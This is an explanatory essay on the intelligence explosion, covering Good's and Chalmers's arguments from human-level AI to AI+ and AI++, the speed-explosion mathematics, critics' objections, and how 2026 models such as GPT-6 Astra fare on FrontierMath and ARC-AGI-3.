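# The intelligence explosion: the argument from human-level AI to AI+ and AI++, and how probable it is

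## What is an intelligence explosion, and what do AI+ and AI++ mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design more intelligent AI systems, which design still more intelligent ones, and so on in quick succession until machines far exceed human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and gave the basic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The philosopher David Chalmers restated that argument as premises and a conclusion in *The Singularity* (2010), so that a sceptic would have to say which premise fails. Many writers call the process "the singularity", though that word has other meanings too. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and people who have studied the idea disagree about whether one is possible, how fast it would run and where it would stop.

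### Good's argument

Most of Good's paper concerns the brain, and how a machine made of artificial neural circuits might represent meaning as a brain does. The argument for an explosion takes up a few sentences. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. In plain steps, the argument runs:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
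2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at designing machines than any human.
3. If humans designed the first such machine, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. That better machine is a better designer too, so it can also design a machine better than itself.
5. If every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

Good went straight from step 2 to the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and Chalmers supplied the steps in between. Good's best-known line is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out that condition when they quote him, but the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) kept it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it "more probable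 than not" that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, which is evidence against his sense of timing but not against the five steps.

Step 4 is the weak point. Step 2 holds by definition, because Good's machine is better than humans at every intellectual activity, including design. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the second machine, which is more intelligent than the first, is also a better designer. Step 4 needs a further assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

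### Three levels and three premises

Where Good had one threshold, Chalmers has three:

- **Human-level AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human. Chalmers writes simply "AI" for this; the longer name avoids confusion with AI systems in general.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

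A system that matches a competent professional but falls short of the best human minds is only human-level AI. AI+ is a lower bar than Good's machine, which had to be far ahead of everyone at everything. The lower bar makes the argument easier to start, but "more intelligent overall" leaves open whether an AI+ is any better than a human at designing machines, which Good had settled by definition. Usage has also drifted a little. Shanahan (2012) credits the term to Chalmers but describes an AI+ as the successor that a human-level AI engineers or turns into, while Chalmers's definition doesn't specify who builds it.

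A system counts as AI+ if it ranks above the most intelligent human, but calling it AI++ means comparing its lead over that human with the human's lead over a mouse. This comparison requires a scale that measures distances as well as rank. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to scales that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence. The mouse only sets the rough size of the gap. Awret (2012), summarising the argument in *Introduction* for a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, wrote "ants" instead, which does not affect any step of the reasoning.

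With the levels in place, the argument has three premises:

1. *Equivalence.* There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. *Extension.* If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. *Amplification.* If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision to stop. He supports equivalence by pointing to brain emulation and evolution, extension by arguing that we can usually improve on a method that works, and amplification by Good's reasoning.

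Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" covers one "before long" and two "soon afters", so it also means roughly within centuries, but allows about a century more. He chose these spans to be conservative. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021, in a 1996 article that he later marked obsolete. Chalmers thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps, but his argument doesn't require it. A reader can accept every premise while expecting the step from AI+ to AI++ to take thirty years, which is slower than the word "explosion" suggests.

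The time limits matter, even though they are long. The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since human intelligence is already growing by other routes, such as the Flynn effect (the rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade), and would reach AI++ levels eventually. Chalmers (2012) replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that three points a decade for 300 years is 90 points, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near a gap like that between human and mouse. He granted that economic and cultural development may be stronger than the Flynn effect, but saw little reason to think it could open such a gap within centuries.

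### The speed explosion

A different argument, about how fast machines think, often appears alongside Good's. It starts from the observation that computer speed doubles at regular intervals. Chalmers calls the result a speed explosion and quotes a short version of the argument from Yudkowsky's 1996 article.

Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two subjective years of work, a subjective year being as much thinking as a researcher at human speed does in twelve months. Now let human-level AI systems do the work, running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years fit into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and the total is

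2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 calendar years.

After *n* doublings, the systems run at 2ⁿ times their starting speed, and 4/2ⁿ years remain before the limit. The table compares this with ordinary growth, in which speed doubles every two calendar years.

| Calendar years elapsed | Speed, one doubling every two calendar years | Speed, one doubling every two subjective years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
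| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value |

The middle column shows *exponential* growth, which has a constant doubling time and a finite value on every date. The right-hand column shows *hyperbolic* growth, in which the doubling times shrink so fast that the quantity passes every finite value by a fixed date. Its points lie on the curve 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years elapsed. For there to be such a date, the doubling times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If successive doublings took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum would grow without limit, and speed would be finite on every date. In Yudkowsky's version each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the sum is finite.

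Chalmers traces the argument to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Ray Solomonoff was an AI researcher, and his model has a slightly different engine, the price of computing. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then

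d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

In the first equation, spending adds machine researchers, and it adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, researchers make computing cheaper, with the constant *A* chosen so that a community of fixed size doubles *x* every four years. Growth in each quantity speeds up growth in the other, and for any positive rate of spending *c* goes to infinity in finite time. With *R* = 0.1, which Solomonoff equated with ten million dollars a year at the prices he expected for around 2025, this takes about 11 years. With ten times the spending it takes about four and a half years, and with a tenth of the spending a little over 21. A hundredfold difference in budget therefore changes the waiting time by a factor of less than five.

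Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid before that point. He doubted the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He claimed only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold over those 11 years. The growth he described also comes partly from an increase in the number of machine researchers, which Chalmers suggests calling a "population explosion".

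Speed and intelligence are logically independent in Chalmers's scheme. Each generation of systems could be more intelligent than the last while running on the same chips. A human-level system could also run a million times faster each year without becoming AI+, because he stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. This keeps the arguments about speed and intelligence separate, but speed would still matter in practice, since a human-level system running at a million times human speed would do a million years of thinking in a year.

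The two explosions are most dramatic when combined. Chalmers imagines that in two subjective years each machine can produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Without the limits that physics places on speed and energy, this would produce infinitely many generations within four years. A limit on speed alone would hardly slow the process, though. Suppose speed stops rising after 20 generations, at about a million times human level. By then intelligence has grown almost sevenfold. Each later generation still needs two subjective years, but at that speed they pass in about a minute. Intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting value after 29 more generations, which take half an hour. The result depends much more on the assumption that two subjective years of thought are always enough to find the next 10%.

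### What "singularity" can mean

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value. Similarly, the word's strict sense in this debate is a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers uses it in a more moderate sense, to mean an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not it involves a speed explosion or infinities.

Authors use the word "singularity" in different senses, which Yudkowsky sorted in 2007 into three schools. The "accelerating change" school, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology as a whole advances faster and faster. The mathematician John von Neumann made an early remark along these lines, which Stanislaw Ulam recorded in 1958, about ever-accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The "event horizon" school, associated with Vinge, holds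 that we cannot predict what happens once minds greater than ours exist. Only the "intelligence explosion" school, associated with Good, requires machines that design machines more intelligent than themselves. The first two claims could be true without an intelligence explosion. Technology could accelerate for a century with humans doing all the designing, and a single AI+ that never built a successor might be enough to make the future unpredictable.

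Popular definitions of the singularity often include an AI takeover. Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, describes the singularity as the moment when AI surpasses its creators in intelligence "and takes over the world", and thinks the idea has the marks of an urban legend. Takeover is not part of Good's argument. What very intelligent machines would do is a separate question, so doubts about a takeover don't weaken the argument for an explosion.

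### Intelligence as behaviour

For this argument, Chalmers treats intelligence as wholly a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means the physical outputs a system produces. Philosophers he cites, such as John Searle and Ned Block, have argued that a machine could do everything a person does and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument doesn't depend on who is right. If machines produce what look like superintelligent outputs, they will transform the world whether or not they are conscious.

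Several commentators still thought Chalmers had left out something essential. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replied that the argument never equated intelligence with information-processing. Anyone who equates intelligence with understanding can substitute "understanding" in the premises, and if bodies and culture are necessary, builders can give an AI system a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems. The substitution is reasonable, but each version of the argument needs its own version of the link in step 4, and deeper understanding is less obviously linked to designing better machines than greater programming skill is.

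### Are the levels well defined?

Chalmers presented the argument in a talk in New York in 2009, before the paper came out. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci was in the audience and attacked it on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), in a post that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies republished in full. Pigliucci complains that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and gave no positive reasons for his premises. He adds that the phrase "absent defeaters" reduces the argument to saying that something is true unless proven false. He also accuses Chalmers of extrapolating from computing power, and of retreating to an unspecified quantity "G" when asked how to measure intelligence.

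The published paper addresses most of this. It defines the levels and argues for each premise. Chalmers accepts that the conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater, so he defines defeaters as only what stops systems from using capacities they already have. If the capacity is missing, for example because nothing more intelligent than a human can be built, then a premise is false and appealing to defeaters cannot save it. On extrapolation, the paper identifies software as the main bottleneck and calls hardware trends a poor guide. *The Singularity, Again*, a post on The Brains Blog, said that Pigliucci had understood the argument poorly, but he was reviewing a talk, and some of what he asked for may have been only in the paper.

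His point about measurement is harder to dismiss. Chalmers first assumes, for simplicity, that a single measure of intelligence exists, but later shows that the argument needs neither that measure nor a definition of intelligence. It can use any cognitive capacity G that is *self-amplifying*, meaning that increases in G go along with at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. We must also be able to create systems with more G than we have ourselves. Finally, some capacity H that we care about must rise when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If these conditions hold and no defeater intervenes, both G and H explode.

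This version also answers a sharper objection than Pigliucci's. In a discussion reported by The Brains Blog, Block suggested that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that would not explode. On the G-and-H version, one trick is enough to start the process if it improves itself. Chalmers admits that it is an open question how many of the other tricks would improve along with it, though he finds this more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. The paper does not provide a scale for G or measure any actual systems, so Pigliucci was right that a good deal of work remained. Even the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who believes that the singularity is near, asked for a better definition of intelligence, according to Awret.

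The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related worry in his contribution to the symposium, *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (2012). As Chalmers reports it, Dennett objects that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answers that a human-centred measure at least captures something humans care about, so an explosion on that measure would matter enormously to us. He adds that the argument may also work on a less human-centred measure, and that Dennett gives no reason to reject any particular premise. The first answer shows that the conclusion would be important if true. It gives less support to the premises, because a measure can capture what we value in a mind, such as wit or good judgement, and still be a poor guide to how well that mind designs other minds.

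## Why expect human-level AI, and then AI+?

Good's five steps start with a machine that already outthinks its designers, and they give no reason to expect that anyone will build one. Chalmers tries to give a reason with his arguments from brain emulation and evolution, and then turns to the step from human-level AI to AI+. He published these arguments in 2010, when he thought no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, so the systems of late 2026 are a test of them.

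### Copying the brain

To emulate a system, in this debate, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Every other organ seems to fit that definition, and he sees no reason why the brain would be an exception. Physics and the record of scientific progress both support the claim that we can emulate the brain. If a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as we like, it can in principle reproduce any machine, and in practice our ability to understand and simulate living things keeps improving. The last premise is nearly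 true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation reproduces behaviour.

Several older arguments against AI bear on these premises. The philosopher J. R. Lucas appealed to Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. Lucas thought a human mathematician could see that this statement is true, and concluded that the mind is more than a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose used similar reasoning to argue that thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm reproduces. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people don't think by applying rules to symbols, as the AI programs of his day did.

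Chalmers thinks that all these objections fail, but he also has a reply that grants much of what they claim. His argument requires an artificial system, which need not be a conventional computer. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanism and Dreyfus allows that it may be one, so engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. This reply leaves the argument as strong as before in Dreyfus's case, because the processes he allowed for include neural networks, which is what today's leading AI systems are. But if Penrose is right that thought depends on physics no computer can simulate, we lose the general reason for believing that we can emulate the brain, and we would have to learn to build with that physics instead. Human-level AI would still be possible, but "within centuries" would be a guess.

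In the symposium on Chalmers's paper, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that humans exceed the power of any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a digital computer), while AI cannot. Chalmers replied that he saw little reason to think humans do. If they do, something in nature gives them that power, and AI builders could use it too.

Searle and Block challenge the last premise by doubting that machines can understand, but Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so their doubts don't affect his argument. He takes more seriously the possibility that some nonphysical part of the mind influences behaviour in a way that nobody can emulate or create artificially, which might make human-level AI impossible. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this strong form, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

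The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky raised the more practical worry that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers replied that, roughly, it is more than likely that by 2100 we will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed another century for the remaining internal structure of neurons and the overall architecture of the brain, and one more for the body and its surroundings. That would put emulation at about 2300, still "within centuries". He was sceptical of a report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which suggested that emulation might be possible within decades, but admitted that his own "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". The emulation argument therefore gives good reason to think human-level AI is possible, but it doesn't help much in predicting when it will arrive.

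### Repeating evolution

According to the evolutionary argument, we can produce human-level AI before long because evolution has already produced human-level intelligence. Evolution did this without intelligence or foresight, and human designers have some of both, so they should be able to do it much faster.

A critic might say that evolution needed supernatural help, extraordinary luck or a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers responds by adding to both premises that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes in the miracle or the luck must then deny the premise that evolution produced intelligence in that way. This doesn't refute the critic, but it makes the inference from evolution to human designers easier to accept.

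Plotnitsky's point about complexity is harder to answer here than for emulation, since hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than a single brain. Chalmers replied that artificial evolution, in which a program varies a population of candidate systems and keeps the most successful, only has to resemble natural evolution in the relevant ways and may take a quite different route. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument that the required complexity is within reach.

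The objection that did most to change his mind came from Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute. It concerns observer selection, the fact that we can only find ourselves in a place where observers arose. Suppose we start out undecided between an "easy" hypothesis, on which intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in a thousand, and a "hard" one, on which it evolves on one in a billion. In a large enough universe, intelligent beings will almost certainly evolve somewhere on either hypothesis, and they will find that evolution succeeded on their planet. The fact that it succeeded on ours therefore leaves us undecided. But if the hard hypothesis is true, people who try to repeat what evolution did may face odds of one in a billion.

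How much this weakens the evolutionary argument depends on how one should reason from one's own existence. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the *self-indication assumption*, which favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. In the example, the easy hypothesis implies a million times as many inhabited planets, so if each has a similar number of observers, the odds go from even to a million to one in its favour. The assumption therefore rescues the evolutionary argument, but it has the drawback of favouring any theory that implies more observers, whatever else is wrong with that theory.

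Parallel evolution is a less controversial kind of evidence. Octopuses evolved considerable intelligence on a branch of the tree of life far from ours, and humans could have existed even if octopuses had not become intelligent. Observer selection therefore doesn't fully explain octopus intelligence, although Chalmers reports that Shulman and Bostrom do not think the issue is straightforward. Octopuses are much less intelligent than humans, so they are better evidence that the early steps towards intelligence are easy than that the last ones are.

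Chalmers concluded that the emulation argument should be primary and the evolutionary argument secondary. That seems right, and observer selection helps explain why. Even if evolution needed a lot of luck to produce the brain, the brain now exists, and copying it does not require the same luck.

### Improving on a method that works

Suppose that someone builds human-level AI. Chalmers's case for expecting AI+ soon afterwards depends on what he calls an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. The argument is:

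1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. Soon after, we will have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending it will yield AI+.

Chalmers says only the first premise needs a defence, because the other two follow from the definition, but this doesn't quite hold. Human-level AI need only match an average person, while AI+ has to beat the most intelligent one, and a method could be easy to improve and still reach its limit somewhere between them. The argument needs a method that can be improved enough to cross the whole human range.

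Not every method of creating human-level intelligence can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is our standard method, but doing it better does not give us more intelligent babies, at least without genetic engineering. Brain emulation is similarly limited, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation of an average brain is no more intelligent. So the method behind Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI does not, on its own, lead to AI+.

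In machine learning, people write a learning algorithm and expose an initial system to data or an environment, and the system develops its abilities through that process. This method is extendible because developers can improve the algorithm or train the system further. Artificial evolution is extendible for the same reason. So is writing a program by hand, since programmers can improve almost any program, although Chalmers doubted that anyone would reach human-level AI that way. He also argued that a method that isn't extendible may lead to one that is. For example, researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, and use them to find out how thinking works.

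The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the step to AI+ requires only a small, finite extension, and that he never expected one method to reach AI++. Igor Aleksander, also an AI researcher, held that designing a system more intelligent than ourselves would require complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Machine learning is a counterexample, because it may reach intelligence by a different route from ours. The developers of current systems lack a complete psychological theory of themselves or of the systems they train.

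That leaves the possibility that humans are at a limit. Perhaps nothing can be more intelligent than we are, or there is no easy path upwards from systems like us, or our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level. Chalmers finds none of these very plausible in advance, and each would be a remarkable coincidence. People differ a good deal in intelligence, so at least the average person is not at the limit.

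People could also reach AI+ without first building human-level AI, by enhancing their own brains with drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants. Chalmers defines human level by current standards and counts systems with nonbiological parts as artificial, so a person with a good enough implant would be an AI+. He expects enhancement to be at best a first stage, because biological tissue is slow and brain architecture may impose its own limits.

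### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

Machine learning, rather than emulation, produced the systems that now come closest to these thresholds. The best known is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026. Discussion of it has focused mainly on two benchmarks that measure very different things.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 and had reached the test's ceiling. An average person could solve hardly any of these problems, so in this field Astra is far past human-level AI. The score is less informative about AI+, because the problems have definite answers that their writers already knew, and a nearly perfect score cannot show how far Astra's ability extends beyond the test.

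ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, measures what a system can learn without specialist knowledge. Its small, turn-based games come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the test came out in March 2026, The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* reported that people easily completed games that the best models failed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

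The two set-ups use different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model, passes the model's moves back, and controls what the model retains between moves. ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long history so the model can keep using it.

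OpenAI (2026) had explained in July why this matters, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

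For Astra, memory mattered more than extra reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above Astra's best Standard score, and warns against the widely circulated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. With both models in that harness, the rise is from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%.

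The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people playing a game remember their earlier thoughts without having to write them down.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among players who completed it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. Even Astra's Standard score of 62.7% may be above the human average. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize measured Astra's score on a different set, so the comparison is loose,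 but Sol's scores suggest that the public games are easier, at least for models.

These results are strong evidence that Astra is at least as good as an average human at this kind of learning, but they are not evidence of AI+, because beating the median of 500 ordinary players falls far short of beating the best one. ARC Prize adds that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most of the real world.

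### The dispute over whether Astra is AGI

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Entrepreneur's opinion column *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* says that OpenAI never made the claim. That is strictly right, because Brockman was only guessing how people might later date AGI, but he came close to claiming it. ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" and said that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

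Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with slightly different settings to get the best score. Live Science reports that a draft announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% before the published version gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's table contains both figures, the lower one at maximum reasoning effort and the higher one at the setting below "xhigh". OpenAI did advertise the best of several runs, but the choice of run changed the score by 1.3 points, while the choice of harness changed it by 37.

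Most of the dispute is about what "AGI" means. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The Entrepreneur column requires a system to match or beat human performance at essentially any cognitive task, and quotes a commentator who defines AGI as the point at which you can trust the output without checking it. An average person would fail at least two of these tests, because nobody can do everything that some human can do, and employers routinely check average people's work. Astra could therefore fall short of AGI in all these senses and still be human-level AI in Chalmers's sense.

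### What "human level" means for an uneven system

Astra's scores vary widely by task. The table shows its results in mathematics and games alongside results on professional work from Live Science and Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race*.

| Test | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | learn unfamiliar games | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve expert-level mathematics problems | 98% |
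| Vals Index | professional tasks in finance, coding, law and tax | 63.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard | learn unfamiliar games, with only its own notes | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | administer systems and write software from a command line | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | complete multistep business workflows | 41.4% |

The table shows that a model can succeed at very hard mathematics without being reliable at ordinary work. According to Live Science, the testing firm Artificial Analysis even found that Astra did worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. The lower figures in the table don't show that Astra is worse than a human at office work, because 41.4% is the share of tasks it completed, and an office worker would fail some of those tasks too.

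Sol's abilities were extremely uneven. OpenAI says Sol solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks. Yet on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, it scored below the estimate for the average tester from the general public, even with OpenAI's recommended memory settings.

Newer models are uneven as well. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's general index in the autumn but trailed several rivals at knowledge work (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). It also scored highest on a test of factual recall and hallucination, with 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. In narrower trades, general models can fall far behind human experts. FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* reports that the best general model identified the exact variant of a vehicle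 for 4 of every 20 cars, while expert reviewers were right at the first attempt for 232 of 250. Partly ran that test to promote its own competing product, so the size of the gap needs independent confirmation.

There are at least two ways to apply "human level" to such systems. We could require average human performance or better at every cognitive task. Current systems fail that test, but so does nearly every human. Or we could average performance across tasks, in which case the result depends on how we weight them. The Vals Index, for example, weights each sector by its share of the US economy, so it ranks abilities differently from an index that counts mathematics and car parts equally.

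The choice of weights matters less for people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chalmers warned that correlations found in humans may not hold in artificial systems, and Sol is an example of this. If we average over the tasks people do at a computer, Astra probably counts as human-level AI, far sooner than Chalmers expected, but it does not meet the stricter standard.

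The case for AI+ is much weaker on either reading. These benchmarks compare systems with ordinary people or with fixed answer keys, but the best human minds stand out at open-ended work, for which ARC Prize is still looking for a test. Mistakes about car parts wouldn't rule out AI+, since the most intelligent human may know nothing about cars. The improvement from Sol to Astra supports Chalmers's claim that machine learning is extendible, but some abilities got worse between the two models, so extending the method doesn't guarantee that every ability will improve.

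An intelligence explosion may not require human-level AI. Chalmers points out that the recursive process could in principle begin with a system far below human level in overall intelligence, provided that it can design a better system, which can in turn design a better one. He thought it unclear whether such a system would ever exist, because the human mind was his only clear example of one that could amplify intelligence. Systems with uneven abilities make the possibility easier to take seriously. A model that can't identify a car but writes better learning algorithms than its developers would count as human-level AI only on a generous definition, but it would have the ability that the next step of the argument requires.

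## Why should AI+ lead to AI++?

Chalmers's amplification premise is that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades, absent defeaters. He argues for it by restating Good's argument as a mathematical induction. In an induction, if the first case holds and each case leads to the next, then every case holds.

### The induction

Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. The gap in intelligence between them is δ. For later generations, an AIₙ₊₁ is a system that an AIₙ creates and that is at least δ more intelligent than its creator. The argument runs:

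1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every *n* above 0, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

The first premise is true by definition, and the third requires only that enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence. The argument depends mainly on the second. Part of it is also true by definition, since each system is more intelligent than its creator and, absent defeaters, uses whatever capacity it has to create intelligent systems. The rest is the substantive claim that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create. This claim applies the proportionality thesis. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers stated the thesis in terms of δ, saying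 that among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

An example shows why the thesis has to mention size. Suppose the best human designers score 100 on some measure of intelligence, and the best system they can build scores 110. If that system is a better designer than they are, it can build a successor that scores above 110. This is enough for Good's sequence of ever more intelligent machines. But the gains could shrink. If the successor scores 111, the next system 111.1, and so on, the sequence rises forever without reaching 112. For the induction to work, the first successor must score at least 120, because δ is 10.

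Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, provided that we can build an AI+ of that type and that each such system can produce another. It also needs to hold for only a limited number of generations, say 100, if that many are enough to reach superintelligence.

The induction doesn't establish how soon AI++ would follow AI+. To conclude that it would come "soon after", Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains, so that each later step takes much less time than the step from humans to AI+. That speedup seems plausible for the thinking involved, but less so for work that has to wait for experiments or manufacturing.

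### Steady gains and shrinking gains

Now let δ be a ratio instead of a number of points, and let AI++ require 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses for illustration. With a steady gain of 10% per generation, intelligence after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ times its starting value, which first exceeds 100 at the 49th generation. If "within decades" means 30 years, each generation can take an average of a little over seven months.

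Chalmers also gives an example of diminishing returns, in which a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is then

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.214.

Intelligence never rises by more than about 21% in total, however many generations follow. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the gain in generation *n* is 10% divided by *n*.

| Generations | 10% every time | Each gain half the last | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … |
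| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 1.21 | 1.55 |
| Ceiling | none | 1.21 | none |

In the third case, each gain is smaller than the last, but the total grows without limit. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, pointed out that a system could improve itself infinitely many times and never pass a fixed level, as in the second case. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that diminishing gains can also add up without limit, as they do in the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which eventually passes every finite number.

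Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but "eventually" can be a very long time. If generation *n* is 10%/*n* more intelligent than the one before, intelligence takes about 620 generations to double and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to rise a hundredfold. At one generation a minute, that hundredfold rise would take thousands of times the age of the universe. The absence of a ceiling is therefore not enough for an explosion, which needs gains that add up quickly.

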